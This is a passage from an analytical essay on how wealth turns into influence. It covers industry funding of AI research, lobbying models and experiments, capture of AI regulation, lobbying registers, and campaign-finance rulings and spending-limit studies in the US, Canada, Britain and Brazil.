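Companies also need experts to speak well of what they sell. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to win over scientists. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because they leave out funding that researchers did not acknowledge. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none.

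Citation counts cannot show whether the companies are steering the field or simply funding its strongest researchers and giving them better equipment. Gnewuch and Ruas also report an earlier finding that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. This is more worrying because one would expect such papers to contain criticism of the companies.

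Academics may also depend on companies that pay them nothing. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory as the US government allocated to non-defence academic research into AI. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that the companies regulators might restrain also control the data that scientists need to study their products. A company can therefore prevent an unwelcome study by refusing to share data, without influencing any scientist's conclusions.

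### Disclosure, exclusion and anonymity

Disclosure rules are the mildest barrier to turning wealth into expert authority. They can be thorough. A form that accompanies *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a study of AI systems, asks researchers to declare free computing and model access, shareholdings and relatives' jobs, whether or not they think these affected the work. But such rules depend on honesty. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that, of 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had industry ties that they could have disclosed.

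Charities that advise regulators have to disclose even less. Tax forms list the grants that company foundations make, but outsiders can hardly trace direct gifts from companies or their executives. Agencies could ask every group that comments on a rule to name any donors with a stake in it. This would cost little, and it could deter groups that value their reputation from commenting on a donor's behalf. The president and six board members of the gay rights group GLAAD resigned after the press revealed that it had endorsed a merger involving AT&T, one of its donors.

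Conflict-of-interest rules go further by keeping people with financial ties out of decisions. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty also aims to limit the political effects of the industry's philanthropy. Health ministries lose little by refusing cigarette makers' advice, but a government that excluded everyone with ties to AI companies might lose many of the people who understand the systems best.

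Anonymous donors gain no public admiration from their gifts. But if the recipient knows who gave the money and the regulator does not, the donor keeps the kind of influence that Bertrand and her co-authors found. A Monsanto executive, writing about grants to defenders of the company's weedkiller, stressed the importance of "keeping Monsanto in the background". To prevent this influence, the law should hide the donor's identity from the recipient and reveal it to the regulator. A common fund can come close to this arrangement. Since 1980, the US government and motor manufacturers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute, which commissions independent research on air pollution.

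### Tax relief and the lifetime of foundations

A flat tax credit would give every donor the same relief per pound, and a cap would stop the public from subsidising the largest gifts. Either reform would make philanthropy fairer, but rich donors could still give. Zuckerberg and Chan chose a company over a foundation, which suggests that some donors will give up tax advantages to keep control.

Spend-down rules would make foundations use up their money by a fixed date, as Rockefeller's advisers once offered. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so one that earns 7% can comply and still grow indefinitely. At that return, a $10 billion foundation required to spend everything in equal yearly sums over twenty years could spend about $940 million a year, compared with about $500 million at first under the present rule. The donor's influence would end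 sooner but be greater until then. Spend-down rules would therefore do more to limit the influence of dead donors than that of living billionaires.

### Why the law cannot stop people admiring the rich

When David Lloyd George was prime minister of Britain, his agents sold titles. Parliament made trading in honours a crime in 1925, but courts have convicted only one person under the act, Maundy Gregory, in 1933. A businessman who gives to his party and his local hospital for twenty years, and then receives a knighthood, cannot be convicted unless somebody can prove a bargain. Many of his neighbours may sincerely think he deserves it.

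This makes status harder to protect than votes or official decisions. A law can ban the sale of votes, but people give their esteem freely. Legislators can regulate titles, tax relief and membership of advisory panels, but they cannot stop people from admiring a generous man, or newspapers from praising him, without limiting the freedom of opinion that democracy needs.

Letting peers award honours helps keep wealth from buying status, because a scientist's colleagues can usually distinguish making a discovery from donating money. But peers judge achievements, and money may have paid for the laboratory, assistants and free time that contributed to them. To discount the money, a prize committee would have to guess what each candidate would have achieved without it.

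## From wealth to access: lobbying and its limits

Lobbying means trying to change officials' decisions by dealing directly with them or their staff. A father who writes to his representative about a dangerous road crossing is lobbying, but lobbying laws mostly concern people who are paid to do it. A company can pay dozens of lobbyists year after year, and it isn't obvious what the company gets for its money. Political scientists have proposed three models to explain this, and a rule based on one may achieve little if another is closer to the truth.

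### Favours, information and free labour

In the exchange model, a client offers a legislator campaign money, or the prospect of it, in return for a vote or some effort on a bill. In the information model, a lobbyist changes a legislator's mind by telling her something she does not know, such as how many jobs a rule would eliminate in her district. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that neither model fits how lobbyists usually behave. They proposed that lobbyists mostly give free labour to legislators who already agree with them.

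There are several reasons to doubt that lobbyists mainly buy votes. No court will enforce such a bargain, so either side can take what it was promised and then break its own promise. The sums are also tiny. In one careful study of US farm bills, farm groups appeared to win votes by raising their contributions by only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Groups give most to legislators who already agree with them, and officials regularly consult think tanks and charities that have no campaign money to offer.

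The information model accounts better for the think tanks, but it doesn't explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with their allies, since anyone who wanted to change minds would concentrate on undecided legislators. Legislators also get plenty of other advice on how to vote, from party whips to local newspapers, and they know that lobbyists have a motive to mislead them.

Hall and Deardorff start instead from a legislator's shortage of time. She cares about several issues but has a small staff, and she can influence a bill only by working on it. Suppose she has 40 staff hours a week and divides them equally between cleaner rivers and better school meals. A company that makes water filters sends a lobbyist who offers an hour of expert work for every hour her office spends on rivers. He drafts amendments, finds witnesses and counts likely votes. Even if her staff still split their time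 equally, rivers now get 40 hours and school meals get 20. A colleague who does not care about rivers has no use for the offer, which explains why lobbyists offer their help to allies.

In this example, the cause with a rich sponsor gets twice as much work as another cause the legislator values equally, even though nobody has taken a bribe or changed her mind and the legislator is grateful for the help. Under this model, critics of unequal influence therefore have something to object to even where everyone is honest. The model also suggests that a legislature with few staff will rely more on lobbyists, and that its members may not mind.

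Hall and Deardorff allow that exchange and persuasion happen, but argue that the conditions for them are fairly uncommon. The exchange model has lasted longest in research on trade policy, where economists often treat tariffs as something governments sell to industries. Serlin and You (2026) observe that this view conflicts with much of the evidence on how lobbying works, and take up the subsidy model as an alternative.

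### Donors and meetings

In all three models, a lobbyist can do little without access, meaning the chance to make a case to someone who can influence the decision. Donors get more access than other people, but that alone is weak evidence that donations buy access, since legislators may enjoy meeting people who share their views, and such people are more likely to donate.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, separated the two explanations with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked the offices of 191 representatives, all from one party, to each meet about a dozen of its local members to discuss supporting a bill to ban a chemical. All these members had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and randomly picked one office from each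 set to receive an email describing the visitors as local campaign donors. The other two offices received the same email, except that it described the visitors as local constituents.

| Most senior person the visitors met | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
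| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Being called donors did little to help people get a meeting, but it made them far more likely to meet someone senior. Nothing in the emails indicated that the visitors had given money to the representative in question, or how much they had given. Real donors often hand over large cheques in person, so they may get a bigger advantage.

The percentages rest on small numbers. Eight of the 64 offices told about donors offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, though the evidence is weaker for meetings with the representatives themselves. Some offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. A later experiment, which sent requests for public records to local governments in five states, found no advantage for donors,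 perhaps because answering such a request is a legal duty and takes none of a senior official's time.

Kalla and Broockman also say that we can learn little from their experiment about what happens after the meeting. Only nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. Even when meetings with donors change no votes, they take up time that a chief of staff could have spent with other people.

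### What a former aide can sell

Many lobbyists used to work for the people they now lobby. They say that clients pay for their knowledge of how government works, while critics say that clients pay for their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two explanations by looking at what happens when a senator retires or loses an election. The senator's former aides know as much about procedure as before, but they no longer have a connection in that office.

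Blanes i Vidal and colleagues matched US lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 with records of who had worked for whom in Congress. They compared lobbyists whose former employer had left Congress with similar lobbyists whose former employer, from the same party and chamber, was still there. After a senator left, a connected lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%, or roughly $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. It fell within six months and did not recover. The loss was large if the senator had sat on a committee that controlled spending or taxes, and there was no detectable loss if the departing politician had sat on neither kind.

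This is strong evidence that part of what clients buy is a connection to someone in power. But lobbyists kept 76% of their revenue after the senator left. Some of that probably reflects skill, as lobbyists claim, and some reflects friendships with other officials, which the data do not cover. The Senate result is based on only 88 lobbyists, and a connection to an ordinary member of the House was worth much less.

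### Mergers and political spending

The lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, warned in 1914 that companies with power over a market would seek power over politics. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tested this with US mergers from 1999 to 2017. It tracked companies' political spending before and after mergers, and separately compared companies that were more and less exposed to mergers. Both methods showed large and lasting increases in lobbying after mergers, by the companies and by their trade associations. Some companies set up their first in-house lobbying team. The evidence that merging companies also gave more to election campaigns was weaker.

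Concentration may increase lobbying partly because a large company keeps more of what lobbying wins. Suppose a looser safety rule would be worth $1 million to each of ten firms, but getting it would take $2 million of lobbying. No firm will pay that alone, and each would like the others to pay. If five of them merge, the new company stands to gain $5 million and can profitably fund the whole campaign.

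Companies may also merge because they already expect a political fight over their industry, in which case the merger did not cause the lobbying. Efforts to get the merger approved could explain a brief rise in lobbying but hardly a lasting one. The study is a working paper, and according to *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power*, Equitable Growth's commentary on an earlier version, the results are not robust enough for competition authorities to quantify the link.

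In a column for VoxEU, the three economists suggest that authorities could still consider lobbying power when reviewing mergers. This would interrupt Zingales's loop, in which profits pay for political protection, at the point where the company grows. It would also require officials to predict how a company will behave politically, and a government could abuse that discretion to punish firms that had lobbied against it.

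### Does the government follow the rich?

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied policy outcomes instead of meetings or spending. They took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each change, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against it. In a statistical model that included all of these, the views of the affluent and of business groups helped to predict whether the government adopted a change, and the views of average citizens hardly did. The government adopted about 18% of changes that a fifth of affluent people supported and 45% of those that four-fifths supported. Many journalists took the findings as proof that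 the United States was an oligarchy.

The main difficulty is that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence in a statistical model. In a reanalysis, Bashir (2015) argued that the model tends to understate the influence of the middle. The political scientist Peter Enns argued in the same year that ordinary citizens are often well represented, if only because they agree with richer ones. If 80% of the affluent and 65% of the middle favour a policy, their levels of support differ, but both groups get their way when it passes. Gilens replied that people who get what they want only when someone else wants it too have no influence of their own.

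"When Do the Rich Win?" (2017), by Joseph Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, counted wins and losses in the same data. Majorities of the rich and of the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The poor did worse but sometimes prevailed over the other groups. The proposals on which the rich won did not consistently lean to the right.

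The claim that average Americans have almost no influence does not hold up against these replies. A coin toss would often produce a split of 53 to 47. Gilens and Page's finding about business groups holds up better, because those groups' positions had little to do with what the public wanted, so the model could estimate their effects separately. Even so, the finding shows that the groups' positions predict policy, and lobbying is only one possible reason.

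The dispute also reveals less about wealth than either side's headlines implied. Someone at the 90th percentile was a well-paid professional, perhaps a dentist or a senior manager, who employed no lobbyists. No national poll interviews enough billionaires to measure their views. Pollsters also ask about issues on which voters have opinions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, and hardly ever about the definition of a term in a banking rule. Lobbyists do much of their work on such details, which few voters follow.

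### Capture, and the lobbying of AI companies

Regulators, too, can come to serve the industries they regulate. The economist George Stigler claimed in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), such capture is most likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI.

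People who worry about regulatory capture can draw opposite conclusions from it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, who mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. It argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do, even when everyone is honest. It also argues that lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies whose business AI threatens could capture the regulator and use it to hold AI back. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs to specify who has captured whom and what the rules would otherwise have been.

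Lobbying on AI has grown. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched US lobbyists' disclosure forms for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres and self-driving vehicles. In 2025, 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists (26%) reported working on at least one of these, up from 11% in 2022. The number who mentioned data centres rose from 68 to 406. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, 82% worked for companies or business associations. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on these issues, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

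Public Citizen, which wants strict regulation, says this lobbying has throttled it, but a count of lobbyists cannot establish that. Someone who mentioned AI once in a year spent mostly on hospital funding counts as much as someone who worked only on AI. The clients also want different things. Software companies employed fewer than a third of the corporate lobbyists, and retailers, hospitals and film companies may well want rules that AI developers oppose. In other respects the count is too low, because it misses lobbyists who wrote only "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres, as well as activity that the law does not treat as lobbying. For example, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator runs a consultancy that represents data-centre companies in talks over the rules of a large regional electricity market, and those talks do not appear on the forms.

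*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) relied on news reports instead. It listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research, exaggerating what the technology can do and complaining of unfair rules. Two team members read each of 100 articles and marked every mechanism they found, and the team counted 249 instances. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate or evading existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Almost half of the articles also contained an argument justifying the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

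Twenty-five of the articles were randomly selected from those that researchers had shared in a private forum because they concerned the subject, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, so its apparent frequency depended heavily on who chose the articles. The Reuters figure is also very hard to reconcile with Public Citizen's count. Lobbying seldom makes news because it is routine and happens in private, whereas a lawsuit or a chief executive's speech is public. Counting news stories is therefore a poor way to judge which mechanisms are common and which ones work.

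The coders also found it hard to agree. Working separately, they chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and settled the rest by discussion. Several categories call for a judgement about motives. A minister who repeats a company's claim that a rule is unworkable may be under the company's influence or may have examined the claim and agreed, and a news report will rarely show which. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. That conclusion needs more support than the coding provides. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

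### Putting lobbyists on a register

A register makes lobbying public without restricting it. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organisations that employ their own lobbyists, to report their clients, issues and spending. A later law made the reports quarterly. The Act covers only people who make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier disclosure law in 1954, so registers are the barrier on the safest legal ground.

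In the European Union, the Parliament, Council and Commission have shared a lobbying register since 2021. No law obliges anyone to join, but unregistered lobbyists cannot meet commissioners or the most senior officials, and since 2025 the Commission has extended this rule to more of its managers. Members of the European Parliament must publish their meetings with lobbyists. The EU can remove an organisation that breaks the rules from the register, but cannot fine it.

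Much of what scholars know about lobbying comes from such registers, including the finding about former Senate aides. But some people who help companies influence policy don't have to register. After losing his seat in 2004, Tom Daschle, the former Democratic leader in the US Senate, advised companies on policy for about a decade without registering as a lobbyist. The law counts hours and contacts, so an adviser can avoid registering by telling a client whom to call and what to say while someone else makes the call. Draca, one of the economists who studied former aides, has begun to compare registered and unregistered lobbyists to judge how much evasion there may be.

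The EU's approach suggests a partial remedy. Officials know when they are holding a meeting, so a rule requiring them to publish their meetings depends much less on how visitors describe their jobs. But even complete records have no effect unless journalists and rivals read them, and in the subsidy model those readers would mostly find that legislators had accepted help from people they agreed with.

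### Making officials wait

US law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former members of the House for one. Senior congressional staff must also wait a year, though for House aides the ban covers mainly their old office or committee. President Biden made his appointees accept longer bans, and President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. In the EU, former members of the Parliament must wait six months before lobbying it, and former commissioners must wait two years before lobbying the Commission on subjects they were responsible for.

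If a connection is worth money only while the politician stays in office, a short lobbying ban mostly delays when a former aide can profit from it. After a Senate aide has waited a year, the senator he worked for will usually still be in office. A rule aimed at connections would stop him from lobbying that senator for as long as she serves, but let him lobby everyone else using what he knows. It would also be milder than a long general ban, which could deter able people from taking government jobs. That is a serious drawback in a field such as AI, where officials often come from the companies they oversee and expect to go back. But a former aide could still coach a colleague who makes the calls, which the present US bans on contact also allow.

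### Fundraising and spending

U.S. federal law lets lobbyists donate to candidates and host fundraising events, subject to the usual limits and some extra disclosure. Several states are stricter, though courts have disagreed about whether they may be. One court struck down Connecticut's ban on lobbyists' donations in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld North Carolina's in 2011. Banning lobbyists' donations and fundraising would remove the most obvious way to combine a request with a gift, but their clients could still donate and make that known. Kalla and Broockman's experiment illustrates this limit, since the visitors were ordinary members of a group who had given money to somebody at some point.

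Other reformers would limit the amount of lobbying. Senator Elizabeth Warren, running for president in 2019, proposed a tax of 35% on an organisation's lobbying spending between $500,000 and $1 million a year, 60% on the next $4 million and 75% on anything above that. A company that spent $10 million would owe a further $6.3 million, and one that spent $400,000 would owe nothing. Unlike a cap, the tax would let a company that cared strongly about a bill pay to make its case, and it would raise money to help the other side make its own.

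The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and opponents of a lobbying tax argue that this includes the right to hire someone skilled to do it. A close precedent is the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to strike down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper, which exempted the first $100,000 worth and so fell almost entirely on the largest papers. Congress already limits lobbying by charities, many of which may spend no more than $1 million a year on it, but only as a condition of tax relief. Businesses have no comparable relief to lose except the deduction for lobbying costs, most of which Congress abolished in 1993.

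A tax on total spending would also treat a pensioners' association with millions of members like a company with one controlling shareholder. Legislators could allow a larger exemption for each member, but companies would then have a reason to recruit members who existed mainly on paper. The tax would also give companies more reason to relabel their lobbying as "strategic advice", which would save them up to 75 cents on the dollar. The tax would work only with a much better definition of lobbying than the present register uses.

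### Advocates for people who cannot pay

If lobbyists mainly supply labour, a government can provide that labour for causes that nobody sponsors. In most US states, for example, a public advocate with lawyers and economists argues the customers' case before the regulator when a power company asks to raise its rates. The European Union has helped fund Finance Watch, a group founded in 2011 after members of the European Parliament complained that nearly everyone who lobbied them about financial rules worked for the industry.

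Such advocates are the easiest of these measures to defend on grounds of liberty because they restrict nobody's right to petition. It is harder to say whom they should speak for. Nearly all electricity customers want lower bills, but the public has no single view about AI for an advocate to represent. Advocates also depend on whoever sets their budget. In 2025, conservative members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of paying environmental groups to lobby for its own policies, which, if true, compromised the groups' independence. Funding several groups with different opinions, or letting citizens direct the money with vouchers, would reduce this risk.

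Legislators can also hire more experts of their own, as the researchers who interviewed the 17 AI specialists recommend. The Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for both parties in Congress from the 1970s until Congress closed it in 1995. It cost about $22 million a year, slightly less than Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2024. In-house experts can check a company's claim that a safety test is impossible, and they can draft amendments for members whose causes have no outside backers. They will not stop members from also accepting help from lobbyists, especially former colleagues.

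## From wealth to votes: election spending and its limits

Lobbyists deal with people who already hold office, while election money helps determine who is elected. Outright vote-buying is rare in rich democracies. Campaigns spend the money on television advertisements, leaflets, staff and polls, so legislators who want to limit its influence have to regulate that spending.

### Four kinds of rule

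A quarry owner might want a friendly candidate to run the county because her opponent would tighten the rules on dust. A contribution limit caps what he can give to her campaign, which makes a bargain between them less tempting and means she has to look for other backers. It does not stop him from buying his own advertisements supporting her.

A spending limit caps what someone may spend on an election, whoever supplied the money. It can apply to candidates, parties or outside groups and individuals. Unless it covers all of them, the side with richer supporters can still outspend the other. Candidates under a limit need to raise less, so they can spend less time with donors. But anyone who reaches the limit must stop advertising, even if they have more to say.

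Disclosure rules let the quarry owner keep spending but require him to do it under his own name. Voters may discount an advertisement about jobs once they know who paid for it, and a journalist may notice a gift made a week before a permit was granted.

Public funding doesn't limit anyone's spending either. The county could give each serious candidate a grant, add public money to small donations, or send voters vouchers like those Lessig proposed. Public funding is most effective against what Christiano calls gatekeeping, though the quarry owner could still outspend the candidates it helps.

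### How American judges narrowed the reasons for a limit

Congress adopted all four kinds of rule in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions, then $1,000 per candidate per election, but struck down the limits on spending. The justices reasoned that people give to a candidate to show their support, and that the first $1,000 does this about as well as a larger sum, with less risk of corruption. They found that limits on spending, by contrast, restrict political expression itself. They also refused to let the government hold back rich candidates so that poor ones could compete, and pointed out that candidates who pay for their own campaigns do not depend on other people's money.

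Congress had meant the limits on contributions and spending to work together. After the ruling, candidates could spend without limit but had to raise the money in small amounts, so they needed many more donors. Outsiders who spent independently faced no limit.

The Court for a time accepted one limit on spending for a reason close to fairness. In 1990 it let Michigan forbid companies to spend their general funds on elections because wealth earned in the market is a poor measure of public support for a company's political ideas. This reasoning resembles Walzer's. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court overruled that decision 5–4 and held that companies and unions may spend as much as they like on elections, provided they do not coordinate with a candidate. Two months later, a federal appeals court concluded that if independent spending cannot corrupt anyone, neither can donations to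 groups that only spend independently. These groups, called super PACs, can therefore accept donations of any size.

The Court next took up public funding. Arizona gave participating candidates a grant, and if a privately funded rival and his supporters spent more than that, the state gave the participant about 94 cents for each extra dollar, until the participant's total reached three times the original grant. In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), five justices held that this penalised the rival for speaking, because his extra spending brought money to his opponent. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for the other four, wrote that Arizona was paying for more speech and restricting none. Flat grants remain lawful, but a state now has to guess in advance how large they should be. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Court removed the $123,200 cap on what one person could give to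 all federal candidates and parties together in a two-year election cycle. Martin and Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*, note that the justices divided along ideological lines in all these cases.

### The checking account

In its latest decision striking down election spending limits, *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (30 June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress may not limit what a political party spends in coordination with its own candidates, for example by consulting a candidate about an advertisement and then paying for it. The limits had ranged from $65,300 for most House candidates to about $32 million for a presidential candidate. The Court had upheld them in 2001 as a way to stop donors from using a party to get around the limit on gifts to candidates. By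 2026 the government no longer defended them, and the justices appointed an outside lawyer to do so.

Kagan explains in her dissent how a donor could now get round that limit. An individual may give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, or $7,000 in all. The same donor may also give $44,300 to the candidate's national party and $10,000 to each of its fifty state parties. The candidate can form a joint committee with all of them, which accepts a single cheque for $551,300 and divides it up within the limits. The state parties commonly pass their shares to the national party, sometimes on the same day. Until June, the national party could use very little of this money to pay the candidate's bills. Now it can pay for her advertisements, pollster and headquarters rent, so a donor limited to $7,000 can in effect give her almost eighty times as much.

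Justice Brett Kavanaugh answered for the majority that other rules already prevent this. If a donor tells a party to spend his gift on a particular candidate, the law counts it as a gift to that candidate, and parties have to publish what they receive and spend. A donor who hopes his money will reach the candidate has not bribed anyone, because the party decides how to use it. Kavanaugh added that most states let parties coordinate with candidates largely as they please, and that no evidence of this kind of corruption has emerged there.

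Kagan's argument about the mechanism is more convincing. As she points out, a candidate can promise a subsidy in return for a gift to the joint committee, and the donor need not give the party any instructions. The Court dismissed the idea of such large committees in 2014 as "divorced from reality", but committees of nearly this size existed by 2024. The states' experience is only weak evidence, since corrupt bargains are secret and publishing the size of a gift does not reveal what anyone promised for it.

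Parties still cannot raise unlimited sums, though Martin and Totenberg initially reported that they could. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *NRSC v. FEC* that the limits on donations to candidates and parties remain, national parties may not take money from companies, and super PACs still may not coordinate with candidates. They expect super PACs to stay popular, because a donor can give them any amount.

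The ruling may nevertheless strengthen parties against such groups, which Issacharoff and Karlan would probably welcome. Its immediate benefits are uneven. The ABA Journal (2026) reported that the main Republican committees ended May with $256 million and no debt, while the Democratic ones had $127 million and $18 million in debt. The Republican committee that won the case calls the practical impact "asymmetric" in Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* (2026).

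### Is bribery the only good reason?

All these rulings rest on the premise that governments may limit campaign money only to prevent the exchange of "dollars for political favors", or the appearance of it. Kavanaugh ruled out every related reason, including reducing donors' influence, their access to officials and the gratitude officials feel towards them. So neither Kalla and Broockman's finding that donors meet more senior staff nor Lessig's wider notion of corruption would justify limiting donations. The Court has called it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" to restrict some people's speech to make others' relatively louder. Kagan argued on the majority's own terms that the limits on parties helped to prevent bribery.

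The premise has a serious defence. Legislators who may decide that some people speak too much will decide this about their own critics, with their own seats at stake. A ban on bribery gives them less room for abuse because it depends on a particular exchange, not on a judgment about who speaks too much.

Critics can answer that the Court already accepts some limits on political money because unlimited money does harm, and that it has not shown bribery to be the only harm serious enough to justify limits. A month of heavy advertising, for example, may win a quarry owner a policy that harms the county more than one obtained by bribing a single official.

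In *Harper v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada treated that second harm as a reason to limit election advertising by "third parties", meaning people and groups other than parties and candidates. The law let them spend up to $150,000 across the country and $3,000 in any one district, and barred them from splitting into several groups to get around the limits. Stephen Harper, who became prime minister two years later, challenged the law. The Court upheld it six to three because it promoted equality in political debate and kept the wealthy from dominating that debate. The majority held that citizens' right to take part in elections in a meaningful way did not include the ability to mount a media campaign capable of deciding the result.

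Their reasoning is close to Rawls's fair value of the political liberties. It is also open to the abuse that American judges fear, as Ontario soon showed. The Canadian Press' *Top court finds Ontario spending limits on third-party election ads unconstitutional* (2025) reports that third parties accounted for 17% of all spending on the province's 2014 election. The Working Families Coalition, funded by several large unions, spent $2.5 million, much of it on advertisements against the Conservatives. A Liberal government limited such spending in 2017, and a Conservative one later extended the limits to the whole year before an election. When a judge found that this violated freedom of expression, the government passed the limits again using a constitutional clause that lets legislatures override that freedom, though not the right to vote.

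The unions therefore went back to court, arguing that the limit violated the right to vote. Over those twelve months, a third party could spend up to $600,000, while a political party could spend without limit for the first six months and up to $1 million in the next six. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the third-party limit by five votes to four because it let political parties drown out everyone else. York University's *The Right to Know* (2025) notes that the judges found no other Canadian jurisdiction with limits as restrictive.

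The majority still accepted fairness as a reason for limits, but used it to protect outsiders from the parties. McCarthy Tétrault, in *Supreme Court of Canada strikes down Ontario's third-party ad spending limits* (2025), expects carefully designed limits to survive. The Canadian approach therefore lets courts stop a government from using spending limits to silence its critics, though this case was decided by only one vote. Sirota (2015) observed that the federal rules were partly meant to put parties at the centre of election debate, so a limit on wealth can easily become a limit on outsiders.

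Britain goes further and bans paid political advertising on television and radio at all times. Parties get free slots instead, and broadcasters have to be impartial. The ban also covers campaign groups, and it stopped the charity Animal Defenders International from showing an advertisement about the treatment of primates. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban, accepting that protecting the democratic process was a legitimate aim. The British government had argued that only well-funded groups could afford regular airtime, citing the charity's own evidence that commercial advertisers spend more in a day than non-governmental organisations do in a year. It had also rejected a cap on each group's spending, because rich backers could fund several groups.

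In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom*, the court upheld the ban on political advertising by nine votes to eight, in a judgment that Voorhoof (2013) calls controversial. Lewis objects that it departs from the court's recent decisions on such advertising. European practice offered little guidance, since 19 of the 34 countries that the court surveyed banned political advertising in some form and 15 did not. The ban was meant to limit the power of money, but here it had stopped a charity that was far from rich from advertising. Defenders of the ban can reply that without it, the industries the charity criticises could have bought many more advertisements than the charity could.

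The courts also disagree about who must prove the effects of money, and when those effects are uncertain, the side that has to prove them will usually lose. In *Harper*, the Canadian judges accepted a "reasoned apprehension" that unlimited spending would make elections unfair, because such harm is hard to measure. The American justices will not accept conjecture, and in 2026 they treated the lack of evidence from the states as a reason to strike down the federal limits.

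### What happens when limits change

Britain has limited candidates' spending since the general election of 1885. The political scientist Alexander Fouirnaies collected records of more than 70,000 parliamentary candidates from then until 2019. A formula sets the limit in each constituency, and Parliament has sometimes changed the formula in ways that affected only some constituencies, so he could compare them with the others before and after. In "How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?" (2021), he found that when the limit rose, candidates spent more, mainly on advertising, and fewer people stood. Elections became less competitive, sitting members gained a larger advantage, and Labour candidates were put at a financial disadvantage. A limit can thus make it easier for people without rich backers to stand. But for most of this period, the law did not limit what the national parties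 spent, so the findings apply more to local campaigns than to the total influence of money.

Brazil introduced spending limits for mayoral elections in 2016, creating something close to an experiment. The law based each town's limit on the most any candidate had spent there in 2012, with a fixed minimum for towns where that amount was low. Because officials adjusted the two amounts differently for inflation, towns just above the cutoff got a limit roughly a quarter higher than otherwise similar towns just below it. "Money and Politics" (2022), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Carlos Varjão, compares the two groups. The stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average and less likely to pay for their own campaigns, and mayors were less likely to win re-election. Health and education did not improve in the short run. This is good evidence that limits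 widen access to office, but wider access does not necessarily lead quickly to better government.

In both countries, tighter spending limits hurt incumbents, which weakens the common objection that limits protect incumbents because challengers need money to become known. American rules might work differently, since outside groups there can spend money that candidates cannot.

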